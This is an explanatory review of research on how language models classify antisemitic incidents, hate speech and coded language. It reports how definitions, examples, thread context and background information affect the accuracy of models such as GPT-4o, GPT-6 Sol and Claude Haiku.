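*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues) was published in July 2026 but tested older models, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.2 3B. The models were given short reports of incidents, not hateful posts, and had to classify whether each incident was antisemitic and what type it was. The main collection had 4,410 reports from American campuses, compiled by the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism at universities.

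Definitions helped GPT-4o classify incidents that mainly involved words, raising its average F1 across those types from 56% to 67%. Its F1 for traditional antisemitic tropes rose from 61.8% to 74.7%. Definitions didn't help with physical acts such as assault, but sample reports raised the average for those from 56% to 66%. The prompt with sample reports also told GPT-4o to assume that every incident was antisemitic.

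Some of the gain probably came from learning the AMCHA Initiative's labels rather than from a better grasp of antisemitism. The definition of "genocidal expression" lists the swastika as an example, and GPT-4o applied that label to one report of swastika graffiti only when it was given the definitions.

The study's clearest example of coded language is the chalk message "Ye was Right", which endorses antisemitic remarks by the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West. Without definitions, GPT-4o labelled it as denigration and missed the link to traditional tropes. With definitions, it correctly added the traditional tropes label but kept the incorrect denigration label. GPT-4o didn't have to decode the message, because the report it was given included an explanation that the words referred to a rapper's antisemitic comments. A model that saw only the three chalked words would have a much harder task.

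Halevy and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 224 real campus news articles that contained words related to Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Only 19 described an antisemitic incident. With definitions in its prompt, GPT-4o had a recall of 52.6% and a precision of 27.0%, so it found 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged about 27 of the other 205 articles.

### Models released in 2026

The best evidence on newer models concerns hate speech in general. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna alongside cheaper models built to choose between fixed answers. On HateCheck's constructed sentences, GPT-6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974, averaged over hateful and harmless texts.

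They agreed with annotators much less on real posts. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.776 on posts from Twitter and Gab, and 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. A far smaller model scored 0.801 on those comments, so GPT-6 Sol may have understood them well enough but distinguished hate from rudeness differently than the annotators did.

Paschalides and colleagues tested prompts with and without each dataset's own definition and label descriptions. Adding these changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. It significantly improved agreement with the annotators in 29% of the comparisons and reduced it in another 29%. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) had also found that the effect of a definition varied between models and datasets.

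Breaking the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combining the answers with a fixed rule helped in 20% of the comparisons and hurt in about 37%. The steps for detecting antisemitism had worked better, perhaps because they let the model weigh its observations.

Firoozfar and colleagues studied coded language in TikTok and Bluesky posts, which cover far more than hate. Without a list of disguises, GPT-5.4 recognised 80% of the posts with altered spellings as coded, but only 56% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. With the list, the figures rose to 94% and 71%. The difference between distorted names and ordinary words used as codes therefore probably persists in newer models.

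*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese reviews. All the models had a definition of coded language and some examples, but none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews, though with lower precision.

### What each kind of context adds

The table uses two studies to show the share of coded posts or antisemitic incidents that each model detected and the share of other texts that it wrongly flagged. The GPT-5.4 figures are estimates based on the published accuracy and average recall.

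| Added to the prompt | Model | Correctly detected | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of ways to disguise a meaning | GPT-5.4 | 60% → 77% | 7% → 10% |
| Definitions of antisemitism and its types | GPT-4o | 97.6% → 90.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Definitions of antisemitism and its types | Llama 3.2 3B | 98.4% → 98.5% | 1.6% → 13.4% |

For GPT-5.4, the list seems worth the extra false alarms if people review the flags. The definitions weren't worth using for the other two models on this yes-or-no question, although they had helped GPT-4o sort incidents by type. The incidents in this comparison come from the Anti-Defamation League, an organisation that monitors antisemitism. GPT-4o itself wrote the harmless texts, which were reports of events such as Passover meals and folk-dance classes. Its false-alarm rate of zero therefore doesn't predict its performance on real news, where it wrongly flagged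 about 13% of the campus articles without an incident.

Nobody has isolated the effect of naming the source. The longer prompt in *IYKYK* named the forum, but it also added instructions and examples, and any of these could have produced the ten-point gain. Naming 4chan might also make a model mistake the name of a user who really is called Abdul for a coded term, so a proper test would include harmless posts labeled with the same source.

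The thread can make errors worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not a nearly identical sentence with "they" instead of "you".

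Replies deeper in a thread contain more of these words, so Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with each level of replies, but the human labels did not. Among replies, Haiku's error in that trend was 1.29 percentage points per level when it was given only the comment, and 1.59 when it was also given the comment being answered. The raters had judged each comment alone, so a few of the ratings Haiku changed after seeing the earlier comment may have been justified. But Yue and Vance found that changing "you" to the third person removed two thirds of the false rise across all the comments in a sample, which suggests that the pronoun is the main cause. Taunts like "Abdul" usually address somebody directly, so a newer model could flag one correctly because of "you" rather than the name.

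Background information about a group can have a similar effect. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gave a classifier background information that a language model had written. One post warned readers that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, would ruin their lives. The classifier labeled it hateful after receiving a long description of groypers and their ideology. In other cases, the background made hateful posts look merely descriptive, and the classifier missed them.

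Quotations that show a word in use can also distort a model's judgement. Franzese and colleagues asked a small model which of 2,503 words had both an offensive and a harmless sense. It chose 522 from dictionary definitions alone, and 2,427 when the prompt also contained quotations and two worked examples. The researchers blame the quotations, because the model gave too much weight to offensive ones, and to harmless ones when they were in the majority.

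A glossary entry for the exact term is the most specific help a prompt can offer, but its benefit is hard to measure from existing work. The DE-BIAS project gave its language models such explanations and got better results than software that used no language model. It made no other comparison, so the improvement doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Outdated names are still missing

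None of these tests shows how a model released in 2026 scores an outdated group name in friendly and hostile sentences. Franzese and colleagues' list of changed words is mostly terms such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". HateCheck covers slurs and reclaimed slurs, so a near-perfect score on it doesn't show how GPT-6 Sol would treat "Mohammedan".

The closest case again involves GPT-4. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that gives feedback on insensitive speech about minorities in Bangladesh. One participant shared a screenshot that used "upojati", literally "sub-nation", a name for ethnic minorities that they find offensive. GPT-4 flagged the term and suggested "Adibashi" or "Indigenous Peoples" instead. It did not comment on a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in the same text, even when the system gave it relevant documents.
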